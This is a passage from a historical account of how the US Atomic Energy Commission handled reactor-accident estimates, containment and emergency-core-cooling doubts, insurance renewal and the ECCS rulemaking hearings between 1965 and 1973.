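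The commissioners heard nothing about the study's progress until Beck briefed them on 17 March. They did not want to release the worst case, but they knew that the extension depended on some version of it. They leaned towards Vann's idea of a short letter. Seaborg's journal shows that at the same meeting they approved a separate staff report that recommended renewing Price-Anderson. They also told the staff to revise a draft letter to the Joint Committee about the update, and agreed to discuss the subject with the Atomic Industrial Forum on 2 April. The industry's representatives had already read the drafts, but Congress, which had asked for the study, had received nothing.

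### Palfrey's objection

One commissioner, John Palfrey, changed his mind and told his colleagues on 25 March that they should publish the Brookhaven study. Palfrey was a law professor who had helped direct an influential study of nuclear insurance for the Forum in 1956. He pointed out that the AEC was considering reactors in or near large cities, which made sense only if the safeguards were reliable, while telling Congress that companies could not accept the risk of an accident without government insurance. In effect, he argued, the AEC considered the risk "small enough to impose on large populations" but too great for the companies that built and ran the plants. He warned that "we will look still worse" if the AEC also delayed or rewrote the Brookhaven study.

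Senator Jackson's 1957 answer explains why a company would want insurance against even an unlikely accident, but Palfrey was asking who had agreed to take the risk. Unlike a family living near the plant, a utility could examine the drafts through its trade association and refuse to build without protection.

His objection kept publication under consideration for about a month. On 21 April Beck told the steering committee that the commissioners were considering two versions. The "Short Form" consisted of a brief letter from Brookhaven to the AEC and another from the AEC to the Joint Committee. The "Long Form" added the full drafts on probability and consequences. Neither contained the damage figures, including the $17 billion figure.

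The commissioners chose neither and instead settled on a two-page letter to Holifield that contained less than the Short Form. Seaborg showed Holifield a draft and got his approval before sending the letter. According to Seaborg's journal, the commissioners cleared the final text on the morning of 18 June 1965, on condition that the staff first inform the Atomic Industrial Forum and the American Public Power Association, which represented publicly owned utilities. The attendance list names the other four commissioners but not Palfrey.

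In the letter, Seaborg wrote that major accidents had become even less likely, though he could not call them impossible, and that the consequences could be "substantially more" than the 1957 study had found. He concluded that these answers strengthened the case for extending Price-Anderson. His statements were consistent with the drafts, but he did not mention that a team of scientists had spent months on a detailed calculation, or give the result.

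### A phone call and a truce

The commissioners also tried to keep the drafts' existence quiet. Reporters from the trade journal *Nucleonics* had gotten Brookhaven scientists to admit that there was a study. Ramey, who had promised the study to Holifield, telephoned the journal's editors and persuaded them to print nothing about it. Industry groups had asked to review the finished report, and the AEC agreed to tell them that there would not be one.

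AEC officials feared the coal lobby more than any other audience, but by the summer it had agreed to leave reactor safety alone. On 12 March, five days before Beck's briefing, the commissioners had discussed how to respond to an "onslaught" on nuclear power that they believed the National Coal Association was preparing. Seaborg took the association's leaders to lunch on 20 March. He noted in his journal that he was trying to prevent a public attack and might have persuaded them to postpone the decision for a month. In return, the AEC would try to give them data showing that the market for coal would keep growing.

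In the spring the two sides reached an unwritten agreement. AEC representatives would stop criticising coal plants for polluting the air, and the coal interests would stop criticising nuclear plants on safety. A nuclear executive had argued that an atomic plant might be 150,000 times safer than the routine operation of a fossil-fuel plant. Palfrey, despite his objection in March, favoured peace with the coal industry and wrote in May that a public fight would serve "the interests of no one". But such a fight would have given the public two sets of well-funded critics, one investigating air pollution and the other reactor accidents.

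The truce made it easier to withhold the update, but it is unclear whether the AEC sought the truce for that reason. The lunch took place three days after Beck's briefing, which suggests a connection. But Seaborg's note of the lunch concerns the coal companies' fear of losing customers and does not mention the accident study. Walker also leaves the question open.

### Congress renews the insurance

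The Joint Committee opened three days of hearings on 22 June 1965, four days after Seaborg's letter. The catalogue record for the Joint Committee's *Proposed Extension of AEC Indemnity Legislation* (1965) describes the bills, which would extend the act for ten years and reduce the government's share of the cover. Every utility and manufacturer that testified called the insurance essential. The coal witnesses largely kept to the truce. They mentioned the revision of WASH-740 only once, in passing, and otherwise argued that the law was a subsidy and unfairly prevented victims from suing companies for losses above the limit.

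Holifield spent more of his energy on the insurers. He reasoned that if reactors had become safer since 1957, private companies should raise their cover from $60 million to $100 million, and he hoped that they would one day provide all of it. Although eight years had passed without a catastrophe, the insurers offered only $14 million more, explaining that their reserves could not support a larger sum. They promised to try to reach $100 million within ten years. *Nuclear Energy*, a paper in the actuaries' professional proceedings, confirms the new limit of $74 million from January 1966.

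Another witness, Adolph Ackerman, argued that Price-Anderson encouraged utility managers to leave responsibility for safety to others, because the government would pay for the worst accidents. Holifield asked the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1965) for its opinion, and the committee replied in July that it had seen no evidence of this in its reviews.

The Joint Committee unanimously recommended the extension in August, and Congress passed it by a large majority. Total cover remained $560 million, and the government's share fell by a dollar for every dollar that private insurers added. Once the insurers reached $74 million, the government covered the remaining $486 million.

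Under the new law, victims still had to sue under state law and might have to prove that the reactor's owner had been negligent, which could take years or fail. Both the AEC and outside lawyers had identified this problem. Congress addressed it in 1966 by requiring owners to give up the defence that they had not been negligent, along with several others, after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The AEC defined this in 1968 as a substantial release of radioactivity that also caused substantial harm outside the plant, such as five people dead or in hospital within thirty days, or $5 million in damage. People with smaller losses still had to use the ordinary courts, and everyone had to show that the accident had caused their injury.

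### "No new report is in existence"

In August 1965 David Pesonen, who had led the campaign against a planned reactor at Bodega Bay in California, asked Palfrey for a copy of the new study. Palfrey had mentioned it in a speech to the Atomic Industrial Forum the previous December. He sent Pesonen a copy of Seaborg's letter instead. Pesonen wrote back that the letter did not answer his request and seemed to show that the update was finished. Palfrey replied that the AEC had looked again at its earlier study, but "no new report is in existence or contemplated".

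In October Pesonen published an article in *The Nation*, a political magazine, that accused the AEC of having "abandoned or suppressed" the update to protect its public image and the insurance law. The AEC answered inquiries about the article by repeating what Palfrey had told Pesonen. It did not disclose how much work Brookhaven had done or what the scientists had found.

Palfrey's statement was defensible only in the narrow sense that Brookhaven had not issued a final report. Beck likewise told his steering committee that the update had "not in fact, been completed". But the drafts on probability and consequences had been largely ready since March, and they remained drafts because the commissioners had decided against publishing them. Pesonen had neither the documents nor the figures, but he had correctly identified what the AEC had done and two of its main reasons.

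The engineers who opposed publication had a better argument than the AEC's public replies suggest. Brookhaven assumed that every safeguard failed and that the containment had a large hole, without showing how likely this was or how one failure would lead to the next. Later accident studies would try to trace those steps. Without that analysis, readers could easily have mistaken the figure of 45,000 deaths for a forecast. But Seaborg relied on the same worst case when he told Congress that the insurance was still necessary. If the assumptions were too unrealistic to publish, they were also a poor reason to renew the law. The AEC could have printed the figures with Cottrell's and Vann's objections so that readers could judge both.

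Walker thinks science lost little when the update went unpublished. In his judgement, it contained no important new method or data and confirmed the obvious point that a large reactor could do more harm than a small one if all its safety systems failed. He also writes that it did not substantially change the 1957 estimates, which is hard to accept because the projected damage had more than doubled. Still, a reactor engineer would probably have learned little from the figures.

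Legislators would have learned more from the update, because Congress was deciding how much money to set aside for accident victims. The $560 million limit would have covered about 3 percent of a $17 billion loss, down from 8 percent of the loss estimated in 1957. The Joint Committee might well have kept the limit anyway. Holifield had requested the study, but he approved the draft letter Seaborg showed him, which had no numbers in it. But neither the other members of Congress nor the people the limit was supposed to protect had a chance to ask whether it was still adequate.

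Walker is more critical of the episode's effect on the AEC's regulators. Beck's staff had first sought the best available estimate. Beck later told the steering committee that the final wording had taken "a long series of complicated maneuvers and negotiations" to find something acceptable to "all responsible parties". Those parties included the officials who promoted reactors and, in practice, the companies that sold and operated them. Walker finds the fear of publicity understandable and the decision to withhold the figures probably inevitable, but he concludes that the AEC's commitment to developing nuclear power had compromised the integrity of its regulation. He also calls the decision inept, because too many people inside and outside the agency already knew about the study. The AEC kept the drafts in its files until 1973.

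## 1965-1971: Doubts about containment and emergency cooling

The unpublished Brookhaven update assumed a large hole in the containment but did not explain how an accident could make one. By the end of 1966, the AEC's outside advisers had described how one might form if the steel vessel around the core burst or if the core melted. If they were right, public safety depended much more heavily on emergency cooling.

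### The pressure vessel letter

Reactor pressure vessels in the mid-1960s had steel walls three to ten inches thick. Designers considered a sudden, large rupture impossible in practice, so they did not design containments to survive one. Large industrial vessels that met the engineering profession's code had an excellent record. But Rogers McCullough, who had signed the ACRS's warning about the Fermi reactor, pointed out in April 1965 that inspectors checked those vessels regularly and had flaws repaired. Reactor vessels had no such inspections, and engineers did not yet know how years of radiation would affect the steel.

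The committee took up the problem when Commonwealth Edison asked to build a second reactor at Dresden, about forty miles from Chicago. At 715 megawatts of electricity, it would be considerably larger than any plant the AEC had licensed. David Okrent, the physicist who had represented the ACRS on the steering committee for the accident study, asked General Electric what would happen if the vessel ruptured. A company representative answered that the containment could survive a partial break but not a complete one.

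The members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards disagreed about whether such a break was credible. They decided to approve the plant because its site was rural, and to warn the AEC not to treat their approval as a precedent for city sites. They also urged the company to provide access for inspecting the vessel during its working life.

The warning went to Seaborg on the same day, 24 November 1965. In *Reactor Pressure Vessels* (1965), the ACRS agreed with the industry that a vessel failure was very unlikely to breach the containment, and said that reactors posed no undue hazard. But it wanted better stress analysis and inspection to make a rupture even less likely. It also wanted designs that would limit the harm if a vessel burst, possibly including a containment that flying fragments could not pierce and emergency cooling that worked even after the vessel had moved or split.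 The committee thought such designs would become "desirable, even prudent" as reactors grew and moved closer to cities.

The AEC released the letter with its own statement attached, which it had never done before. The agency said it was already committed to an "augmented and accelerated" research programme and would keep judging the safety of each reactor case by case. The industry was openly hostile. One unnamed representative asked, "Do they know something we don't know?" A spokesman for Babcock and Wilcox, which made pressure vessels, said the possibility of a massive failure had been "reduced to zero". In private, the commissioners worried that the letter would affect pending applications and make nuclear plants too expensive to compete with coal.

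The committee still got much of what it wanted on inspection. In August 1967 the regulatory staff issued detailed guidelines for building and checking vessels, over the industry's objections, and the engineers' society later added several of them to its code. By July 1968 the ACRS was satisfied that manufacturers had made substantial progress. It found much less progress on designs that could withstand a rupture. Nobody knew what those designs would cost, whereas inspection was relatively cheap. The committee drafted another letter asking for "substantial additional measures" at more populated sites but, for reasons that remain unexplained, never sent it.

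### How a melted core could escape

Okrent later searched old letters and minutes to find out when experts first linked core melting to containment failure. At a meeting in November 1965 they still assumed the two were independent. By June 1966 an ACRS subcommittee was discussing what a large mass of molten fuel would do inside the containment.

The increasing size of reactors had prompted the question. Commonwealth Edison wanted a third reactor at Dresden, and Consolidated Edison wanted a second at Indian Point, north of New York City. Indian Point II would produce 916 megawatts of electricity, about three times as much as the first reactor there. Decay heat rises with power, so a melted core would give off about three times as much heat. But manufacturers had not enlarged containment buildings in proportion, which left less room to absorb the heat and pressure.

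The fuel might melt through the pressure vessel, then through the concrete floor and into the ground. Engineers called this the "China syndrome", after the direction the fuel would be heading. Molten fuel could also hit water and cause a steam explosion, or produce gases that exploded.

The connection mattered because two independent safeguards protect people much better than two that fail together. Suppose, purely for illustration, that emergency cooling fails in one of every 100 loss-of-coolant accidents, and that the containment separately fails in one of every 100. Both then fail in

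1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

of these accidents. But if a melted core always breaks the containment, radioactivity escapes whenever the cooling fails, or in one accident out of 100. The real figure would lie somewhere in between, because no one knew how often molten fuel would get out.

Neither General Electric nor Westinghouse could show how to contain a melted core. General Electric relied on preventing a melt and added a core-flooding system to both Dresden plants. Westinghouse, which was building Indian Point II, offered two flooding systems and a water-cooled "core catcher" under the reactor vessel, but did not consider the catcher a proven safeguard. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards later agreed with Consolidated Edison that the core catcher "need not be an essential engineered safety feature".

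### The letter the committee did not send

In August 1966 the committee again decided to approve the plants and write separately about the general danger. Okrent, now its chairman, drafted a strongly worded letter with two other members, Harry Monson and Nunzio Palladino. They called the accident unlikely but wanted more reliable emergency cooling, and designs that could withstand a melted core even without that cooling. They thought a vigorous effort could bring this work to a high standard within two years.

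The AEC had complained that it received no advance notice of the vessel letter. This time the committee showed the draft to Harold Price, who passed it to the commissioners. On 8 September they asked the committee not to send it.

The commissioners did not think the problem was urgent. They believed the best protection was to make emergency cooling more reliable, and the regulatory staff had no plans to allow reactors closer to cities than Indian Point. But the commissioners also feared that the letter "might lead to misunderstanding by the public" when some people were already opposing Indian Point II. Seaborg, who worried about harm to the industry, offered to set up a task force on core melting and emergency cooling and asked the committee to wait for its report.

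Some members protested that they had approved the two plants on the understanding that the letter would go out, but the committee agreed not to send it. Its members liked the idea of a task force and hoped they had already made their point with the draft. They also did not want to help critics in the industry who called them capricious or hostile to reactors.

On 12 October the ACRS sent its *Report on Reactor Safety Research Program* (1966) instead. The committee listed thirteen research topics, with molten fuel first and emergency cooling second, and asked the industry to study designs for accidents in which emergency cooling failed. The draft had contained a warning, but in the report the committee did not write that a melted core might break the containment. A specialist could have worked out the committee's concern, but other readers would have seen a request for research.

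In the meantime, a licensing board had approved construction of Indian Point II. The board noticed that the ACRS wanted more emergency water for the plant and wrote on 3 October that this reflected "a concern not heretofore expressed" in the committee's reports. Less than four weeks earlier, the commissioners had asked the committee to hold back the explanation.

A year later, Elizabeth Hogan, a critic of the plant, quoted the board's remark in a letter to the Joint Committee. Her group had tried to take part in the licensing case, but the board had not let it raise its questions. She asked whether the company had to show its final cooling design to the ACRS before committing to build it. The Joint Committee's executive director, John Conway (1967), forwarded the letter to Seaborg. Her question was sensible, although she did not know about the withheld draft.

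The commissioners could not order the ACRS to hold back the letter. But the committee's duty to publish did not cover general concerns like this one, so the warning could stay private if the members agreed to the request.

### The Ergen report

Price chose William Ergen, a reactor safety expert at Oak Ridge and former ACRS member, to lead the task force. Six of its twelve members came from industry, and the rest, including Ergen, came from laboratories or research institutes that the AEC funded. Ergen told the ACRS in December 1966 that the report might be "too optimistic" because of the group's membership.

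The AEC had asked for a report in about two months, but the work took a year. All the members agreed that a melted core would probably breach the containment if emergency cooling failed. They disagreed about how far to trust the cooling. Industry members did not want to cast doubt on plants already running or approved. Ergen and a minority thought many of the conclusions were "judgments rather than solid fact" and considered publishing a dissent. They dropped the idea after the others agreed to some changes.

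The AEC then asked for changes of its own. Seaborg expected the report to "cause some excitement", and Commissioner James Ramey worried that people would read certain passages out of context. At the regulatory staff's urging, the task force put more emphasis on how carefully engineers designed reactors and how unlikely severe accidents were. These edits made the report more reassuring, but it kept its central finding that current knowledge was "insufficient to conclude with certainty" that containments would hold after a core melted. The task force estimated that molten fuel could get through in a few hours to a few days.

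The Ergen task force found that an accident could itself break the containment. In some ways this was more disturbing than the Brookhaven accident study that the AEC had withheld in 1965, whose worst case also required some other misfortune, such as an open door in the containment building. Yet the AEC published the Ergen report in October 1967.

The AEC drew as little attention to the task force's report as possible. The commissioners chose the least informative of several draft press releases, which announced only that the task force had finished and that its work would be "of great value". They also withdrew the report's "WASH" number, which made it harder to find. Anyone who knew about the 226-page report could read it in the AEC's public document room.

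The task force wrote that "sufficient reliance" could be placed on existing emergency cooling. It recommended more research on emergency cooling and higher standards for the pipes, pumps and valves whose failure could cause an accident. It suggested only a small effort on designs that could withstand a melted core. The regulatory staff thought existing tests did not justify so much confidence in the cooling. The ACRS complained in February 1968 that the report contained little about new designs, although the committee's call for them had led the AEC to create the task force.

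The task force had also paid little attention to the reaction between hot zirconium and steam. It had reasoned that fuel would not melt until the cladding reached the melting point of zirconium, about 3,600 degrees Fahrenheit, but the reaction could make the cladding shatter well before that. Joseph Lieberman, who ran safety research for the AEC's own reactor developers, warned his colleagues the same month that the margin of safety was "not large, at best".

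### Money for the breeder

Engineers had planned for years to settle such questions with the Loss-of-Fluid Test, or LOFT, a small reactor in Idaho that would produce 50 megawatts of heat. Researchers would deliberately put it through a loss-of-coolant accident. The original aim was to let the core melt. In 1967, after the new doubts about containment, the AEC changed the aim to testing whether emergency cooling would prevent a melt.

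The main tests kept moving further away:

| Date of estimate | Expected date of the main accident tests |
|---|---|
| January 1964 | By winter 1968 |
| July 1965 | April 1969 |
| 1967 | May 1971 to September 1972 |
| November 1969 | From 1975 |
| Early 1970 | Late 1974 |

(LOFT did not run an accident test with a nuclear core until 1978.)

The change of purpose was sensible, but it meant redesigning the reactor and nearly stopped construction for two years. Managers at Phillips Petroleum, the contractor, performed badly. Milton Shaw, who had become head of the Division of Reactor Development in 1965, also insisted that LOFT meet strict quality standards. Phillips objected that the standards made little sense for a reactor it was going to damage on purpose. Shaw replied that a faulty part could ruin an experiment. Both had a point. The standards added to the delay and cost.

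LOFT also had to compete for money. President Johnson's budget office, looking for savings during the Vietnam War, asked why safety research should keep growing when the AEC was already licensing reactors it considered safe. The AEC answered that it had mostly issued construction permits, and that many safety questions had to be resolved before the plants could run. The budget office refused the large increases the AEC wanted, though it did not cut safety research.

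Shaw then had to choose between safety research on water reactors, which utilities were ordering in large numbers, and safety research on the fast breeder, which existed mainly as a plan. He cut the work on water reactors to pay for the breeder. Between 1968 and 1971 the AEC spent about $23 million a year on water-reactor safety, down from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s. Spending on breeder safety was still small, but rose from $5.2 million in fiscal year 1969 to $7 million in 1970.

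Shaw's decision matched the priorities of the commissioners and the Joint Committee, who wanted the breeder quickly. Chet Holifield called it the "highest priority civilian program". Shaw would have changed course only if the commissioners had told him to. The officials in charge knew that important questions about water reactors were unresolved but did not think they were urgent. There is no evidence that anyone cut the research to avoid a bad result.

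The regulatory staff had little say in research priorities. In 1965 the commissioners set up a committee of regulators and developers to agree on them, but it never set any. By May 1971 the committee had not met for a year, according to the ACRS's *Reactor Safety Research Subcommittee Meeting* (1971). At the subcommittee meeting Andrew Pressesky, who managed safety research under Shaw, said their division did not feel obliged to maintain a "sufficient" programme. He expected spending on water reactors to fall eventually to about $5 million a year, with the industry adding a similar sum.

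The industry was unenthusiastic about paying for the research. Manufacturers thought their plants were already safe and that the AEC should finance answers to questions it had raised. In March 1967 Theodore Rockwell, who led an Atomic Industrial Forum task force on the research, complained to Shaw about the emphasis on very unlikely accidents. He argued that every safeguard against an improbable event adds equipment, which can create new hazards. He was also frustrated that neither the regulatory staff nor the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards would say how much evidence was enough. But he wanted quick experiments to find out whether the proposed safeguards had weaknesses.

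Even the ACRS had doubts about LOFT. In *Reactor Safety Research* (1969), the ACRS told Seaborg that a lack of money had stopped, slowed or prevented many projects. A majority opposed continuing LOFT if it crowded out other urgent work. Manufacturers would still rely on calculations for full-sized plants whatever LOFT found. Idaho researchers also said that the greatest uncertainty was how emergency water would spread through the core before flooding it, which LOFT could not study well. The best argument for LOFT was that testing the whole accident might reveal something unexpected, but a much smaller experiment did that a year later.

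### The emergency water misses the core

According to Idaho National Laboratory, which now runs the site, no experiment anywhere had reproduced a loss-of-coolant accident in a large reactor. To prepare for LOFT, researchers used a model they called "semiscale". It had an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a commercial plant, and a single loop of pipes for the cooling water. They heated the core, let the water escape through a break and then injected emergency cooling water.

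In November and December 1970 the Idaho Nuclear Corporation, which had taken over the project from Phillips, ran four of these tests. About 90 percent of the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The researchers reported in February 1971 that the water had provided "little or no cooling".

Steam had pushed the water back. In a pressurised-water reactor, emergency water enters the vessel beside the core, sinks to the bottom and then rises between the fuel rods. George Brockett, who led the Idaho work, later explained that in a real plant a column of water only about 16 feet high would force it up through the core. Each foot of water adds about 0.43 pounds per square inch, so the available pressure is

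16 × 0.43 ≈ 7 pounds per square inch,

or about half of normal air pressure. Steam trapped above the core does not need much pressure to hold back the water.

The tests did not closely reproduce conditions in a power plant. The model core was one-sixteenth of the full length, and its water channels had a different shape. Real plants had two to four loops, so water blocked in one might reach the core through another. The results were also less applicable to boiling-water reactors, which had a different cooling system. The tests therefore did not show that 90 percent of the water would miss the core of an actual reactor.

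But none of the researchers had expected the result, even in the model. Engineers used the same kinds of calculation to design commercial systems, so they could no longer be sure how much margin those systems had. One scientist on the project was "pretty sure" that emergency water could flood a real core, but could not say by how much the water would exceed the minimum needed.

Researchers at Oak Ridge had meanwhile found that fuel cladding might swell by more than 100 percent when a reactor lost its coolant. Industry experiments had suggested that the swelling would not exceed 60 percent. Gas inside the hot fuel rods causes the swelling, which can block the channels between them. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had told Shaw in April 1967 that researchers were paying too little attention to distorted fuel.

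Oak Ridge also found that cladding could become brittle below 2,700 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,480 Celsius), the temperature up to which manufacturers said it would hold. In the laboratory it became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500 degrees, or thirty-five minutes at 1,950. Prompt cooling could still prevent this, but the semiscale tests had just cast doubt on prompt cooling. According to the minutes of the May 1971 ACRS meeting, the discovery came from a programme in which scientists could follow their own interests, not from industry-sponsored research.

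### "Where else are we in trouble?"

In March 1971 Price told the ACRS that his staff was unsure of its position. Some staff members doubted they could still testify to "reasonable assurance" of safety. Five applications were ready for a decision, and dozens more were waiting. The Joint Committee was already criticising the AEC for licensing plants too slowly.

Price asked a task force of senior regulators to report within a month, and he wanted no public discussion of the tests until then. The chairman was Stephen Hanauer, a former professor of nuclear engineering who had also chaired the ACRS. Pressesky soon told him that eight of the twelve researchers supporting LOFT in Idaho would lose their jobs within months without more money. Technicians had also taken apart the semiscale model to build a better one and had no money to put it back together. When Hanauer asked, "Where else are we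 in trouble and don't know it?", Pressesky told him about the cladding.

The AEC did not report the tests to the Joint Committee at first, although the law required it to keep the committee informed. But scientists had been talking about the results since mid-February, when a researcher mentioned them at a conference while asking the industry for money. Two members of the Joint Committee then heard about the problem on a visit to Idaho. Seaborg quickly wrote to the committee's chairman, Senator John Pastore, that safety margins "may not be as large" as expected and that some licences would be late.

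The committee released his letter. On 26 May 1971 the *Washington Post* reported the failed tests on its front page and suggested that delays to new plants could cause a national power shortage. In a press release the next day, the AEC correctly pointed out that the model differed from a power plant and that a loss-of-coolant accident was very unlikely. But even companies that sold reactors were angry that the AEC had waited so long to respond. One official asked how they could reassure their customers if the AEC "has said nothing".

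On the day of the press release, an ACRS subcommittee met regulators and researchers at O'Hare airport in Chicago. Pressesky said that no one had highlighted emergency cooling as needing research until the semiscale tests. A member of the regulatory staff had just reminded him of the guidance the staff had given since 1967, and in 1966 the ACRS had placed the subject second on its list. Pressesky was right only in that no one had predicted this particular failure.

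Morris Rosen, a regulator who would testify publicly about his doubts in 1972, told the ACRS subcommittee that the computer programs could not predict what would happen after a large break in a pipe feeding the core. He said that the more engineers learned about emergency cooling, the worse it looked. Yet he considered keeping reactors running until LOFT produced results an acceptable risk. He worried more about the turmoil that would follow if LOFT showed that plants needed major changes. Hanauer suggested halting licences as one way to make manufacturers solve the problem.

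The publicity soon brought in some money. Seaborg telephoned the White House budget office and asked for research funds "on a crash basis", which he had never done before. The office reluctantly offered $2 million. A senior AEC manager told the Joint Committee that he thought the programme needed an extra $30 million or $40 million.

### Rules before the answers

Most members of Hanauer's task force thought their calculations confirmed that emergency cooling systems had adequate margins. Others thought the computer programs were unproven and unreliable on important questions, and wanted more experiments.

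Rather than wait, the commissioners issued interim criteria for all plants in June 1971. Owners had to show by calculation that the cladding would stay below 2,300 degrees Fahrenheit (1,260 Celsius) after the worst pipe break, and that the core would cool before the cladding became brittle. No more than 1 percent of the cladding could react with water or steam. Owners also had to assume that no emergency water reached the core while the original coolant was rushing out, which meant losing a quarter to a third of the emergency supply.

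Some plants would have to run at lower power to meet the limit. The AEC expected power to fall by 7 or 8 percent at two reactors in Florida and by about 2 percent at Indian Point II. Owners of newer plants had three months to submit their calculations. Owners of plants licensed before 1968, some of which had hardly any emergency cooling, had until July 1974 to improve it.

Walker writes that the AEC announced the criteria on 19 June, while the ACRS's *Report on Interim Acceptance Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1972) gives 29 June as their publication date. Both dates may be right, because the commissioners planned to print the criteria in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, which could have taken ten more days.

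The AEC hurried largely because the Joint Committee was opening hearings on licensing on 22 June and the members of the AEC's licensing boards were due to meet later that month. Seaborg wrote that the AEC had "an immediate problem to solve" with the boards' attitudes. More than fifty applications were under review, and several regions feared power shortages. President Nixon had just asked Congress to support the breeder reactor, and a dispute about reactor safety put that support at risk. Walker concludes that the AEC acted so quickly mainly for political reasons, since it could have waited for more data if engineering had been its main concern.

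### Reasons for confidence and for doubt

The regulatory staff did have a technical case. They assumed that the largest pipe would break completely and at once, and that every fuel rod would be as hot as the hottest. Since 1966, manufacturers had added pumps, water and backup systems. Other experiments, including tests of core sprays, had matched predictions, although by the autumn some of the staff were questioning the tests of how well water removed heat. The AEC could also make plants run at lower power if necessary. One regulator told *Science* that they would have to make decisions with less "cheerfulness, or confidence" than if they had the missing research.

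The Union of Concerned Scientists reached the opposite conclusion. Scientists had founded the group in 1969 to oppose the misuse of technology in war, and in 1971 it was fighting the Pilgrim nuclear plant in Massachusetts. In July it reported that emergency cooling was "likely to fail" and called for a halt to new operating licences. In October it attacked the interim criteria, arguing that 2,300 degrees was too hot, that the computer programs were inadequate, and that the AEC had no good reason to assume that the core would keep its shape.

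The group had no new experiments, and four tests on a nine-inch core could not show that cooling in a real plant was likely to fail. Its argument that nobody had proved the cooling would work was much stronger. It held nearly the same view of the computer programs as Rosen, but he had drawn a milder conclusion about running reactors.

William Cottrell of Oak Ridge also had doubts, which he sent privately to the AEC. He had objected to Brookhaven's accident study as too pessimistic, so no one could easily dismiss him as an opponent of reactors. His staff did not believe that the 2,300-degree limit would always keep the cladding from becoming brittle.

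Oak Ridge's own measurements show why. Suppose that the time *t* before cladding becomes brittle depends on temperature in the way common for chemical reactions:

*t* = *A* × e^(*B*/*T*),

where *T* is the temperature in kelvins and *A* and *B* are constants. The results at 2,500 and 1,950 degrees Fahrenheit give a *B* of about 20,600, and a time of about five minutes at 2,300 degrees. Two measurements allow only a rough estimate, but on these figures cladding could stay within the temperature limit and still become brittle if the core did not cool within minutes. Cottrell's staff also asked how the criteria would ensure that the core kept its shape. He acknowledged that "wide gaps in our knowledge" made definitive rules impossible, and offered to help improve the interim ones.

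The ACRS supported the criteria with reservations. It had told the commissioners in June that the criteria were "an interim solution only". In January 1972 the ACRS wrote that some provisions "may not be conservative", though it thought the criteria were on balance cautious enough for temporary use. It urged manufacturers to change future designs so that steam could not block the water, even in plants that already met the criteria.

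In December 1971 the licensing board for Indian Point II announced that it did not have enough information about emergency cooling to grant an operating licence. The ACRS had approved the same plant in 1966 after asking for better emergency cooling, while holding back its wider warning at the commissioners' request. The board's decision opened the way for opponents of other reactors to challenge the interim criteria.

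## 1972-1973: The emergency core cooling hearings

The AEC held a separate licensing hearing for each reactor, so by late 1971 it was defending the interim criteria against the same objections in many cases at once, often without the experts who could have answered them. *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1974), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., quotes a legal article that found "an atmosphere of chaos and disorder" in these hearings.

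On 26 November 1971 the commissioners announced that they would settle the matter in a single rulemaking, the process an agency uses to write a regulation that applies to everyone. A board would take evidence on whether to keep or change the interim criteria, under docket number RM-50-1. The hearing opened on 27 January 1972 and ended in July 1973, after 125 hearing days and more than 22,000 pages of transcript.

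### One hearing for every reactor

The change soon affected the Union of Concerned Scientists' case against the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts, in which the group had raised 31 safety objections. The licensing board rejected 17, the group dropped three, and the board accepted one. The board classed the other ten as challenges to the AEC's rules rather than to the plant. It had been considering whether to pass them to the commissioners, but now it refused to hear them and pointed to the rulemaking instead. Boston Edison received its operating licence on 15 September 1972, while witnesses were still arguing over the criteria on which the licence depended.

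The D.C. Circuit judges defended this arrangement. They reasoned that if every objection to a general rule could delay a licence, opponents could "impose a moratorium on licensing". They also cited another judge's view that a single proceeding helped "poorly-financed environmental groups", which could not send experts to dozens of hearings. Both points were sound, but if the critics were right about the criteria, the AEC would be licensing plants under an inadequate rule until the hearing ended.

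About sixty citizens' groups and individuals formed the Consolidated National Intervenors, with technical support from the Union of Concerned Scientists. They faced the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers (General Electric, Westinghouse, Combustion Engineering, and Babcock & Wilcox), and a group of seventeen or eighteen utilities, depending on the source. Three states and a New York citizens' group had smaller roles.

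Nathaniel Goodrich, a lawyer, chaired the three-member board. The other members were John Buck, who served on the AEC's licensing appeals board, and Lawrence Quarles, dean of engineering at the University of Virginia. *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall, 1974) describes the board as "composed of AEC employees", which is misleading about Quarles, whose main job was at the university. Daniel Ford and Henry Kendall were not neutral, since they worked with the Union of Concerned Scientists and wrote their assessment as parties to the case. But they were right that the AEC was judging its own rule, because the board only gathered the evidence and the commissioners made the decision.

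The AEC gave the critics more procedural rights than it had to. An agency can often make a rule after inviting only written comments, but the commissioners let each party question the others' witnesses, required each to produce the documents it relied on, and promised to base their decision on the hearing record. However, no party could subpoena witnesses or use formal discovery to obtain another party's files.

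According to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973), the intervenors had used more than 50 of the first 122 hearing days to question other parties' witnesses. Ford and Kendall call the hearing a "watershed event" because no earlier hearing had let the public investigate the AEC's safety policy and how the agency made it. The unions in the Fermi case had cross-examined the AEC's advisers in 1957, but only about one reactor.

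### Questions outside the hearing

On 23 February 1972, less than a month after the hearing opened, the commissioners complained about its "slow pace" and ordered the parties to concentrate on the technical content of the criteria. The board would assume that a large pipe had broken and ask only whether a cooling system that met the criteria could control the result.

This ruled out evidence on what might break the pipe, how likely a break was, and what would happen to the public if the cooling failed. The board also excluded burst pressure vessels, cracked steam generator tubes and the merits of individual manufacturers' designs. It struck out the staff's own chapter on fuel densification, the shrinking of fuel pellets in use, which had come to light during the hearing.

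The regulatory staff argued that these limits could not have harmed anyone, since critics could still raise an excluded subject in a licence case or petition for another rule. This was fair for pressure vessels, which had their own regulations, and for the details of a particular plant, but not for a core meltdown. At Pilgrim, the Union of Concerned Scientists had tried to argue that the worst accident was a complete meltdown that broke through the containment. The licensing board refused to hear this because such an accident could happen only if the emergency cooling failed, and a system that met the criteria was presumed to work. The appeals court agreed and said the rulemaking was the place to challenge that presumption.

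In the rulemaking, critics could argue that the cooling might fail, but they could not present evidence about the consequences. How much proof of safety is enough depends on those consequences, since engineers can reasonably accept weaker evidence for a device whose failure would ruin a reactor than for one whose failure would contaminate a city. The AEC's own task force had concluded in 1967 that a melted core would probably breach the containment, but critics could not connect that finding to the quality of the evidence for emergency cooling in either forum.

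### The ACRS answers in writing

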